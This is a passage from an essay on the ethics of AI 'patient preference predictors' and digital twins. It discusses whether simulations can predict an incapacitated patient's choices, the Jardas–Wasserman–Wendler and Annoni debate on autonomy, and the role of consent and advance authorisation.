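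The evidence from digital twins is a reason for caution about the first claim. A personalised predictor would have to beat the group-based one, which is a population baseline, and twins given hundreds of a person's answers have often failed to beat the average answer. Few people write about ventilators in their emails. Even good data on what someone said while healthy may not predict what they would choose when ill, and researchers can't check the prediction by asking an unconscious patient. They can test the model on healthy people with imagined cases, but this wouldn't show whether those people would make the same choices in real ones.

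The deeper dispute is whether accuracy would be enough. In *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor*, Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) defend the original proposal, arguing that concerns about autonomy are no reason to reject it. In *It Is Not About Autonomy*, Marco Annoni disagrees with the usual terms of the debate. He argues that giving people the treatment they would have preferred isn't the same as respecting their autonomy, and doubts that a prediction can exercise autonomy for someone who has lost the capacity to decide. He still thinks such models could be justified on other grounds, such as honouring a patient's identity or easing the burden on relatives.

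A patient could meet part of Annoni's objection by authorising the model in advance, much as people appoint a relative to decide for them. She would then have chosen for herself who or what should represent her. This makes consent more important than it is for an ordinary dataset, and gives her reason to specify which questions the model may answer and what should happen if its answers differ from her family's.

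Testing an assistant is much less serious, and Ruth can still answer for herself. If her simulation picks one answer and she picks the other, her choice overrides the simulation's. But Annoni's distinction applies to her too. A company might use simulations of a thousand customers to decide how its assistant should treat them. Even if every prediction were correct, none of the customers would have had a say.
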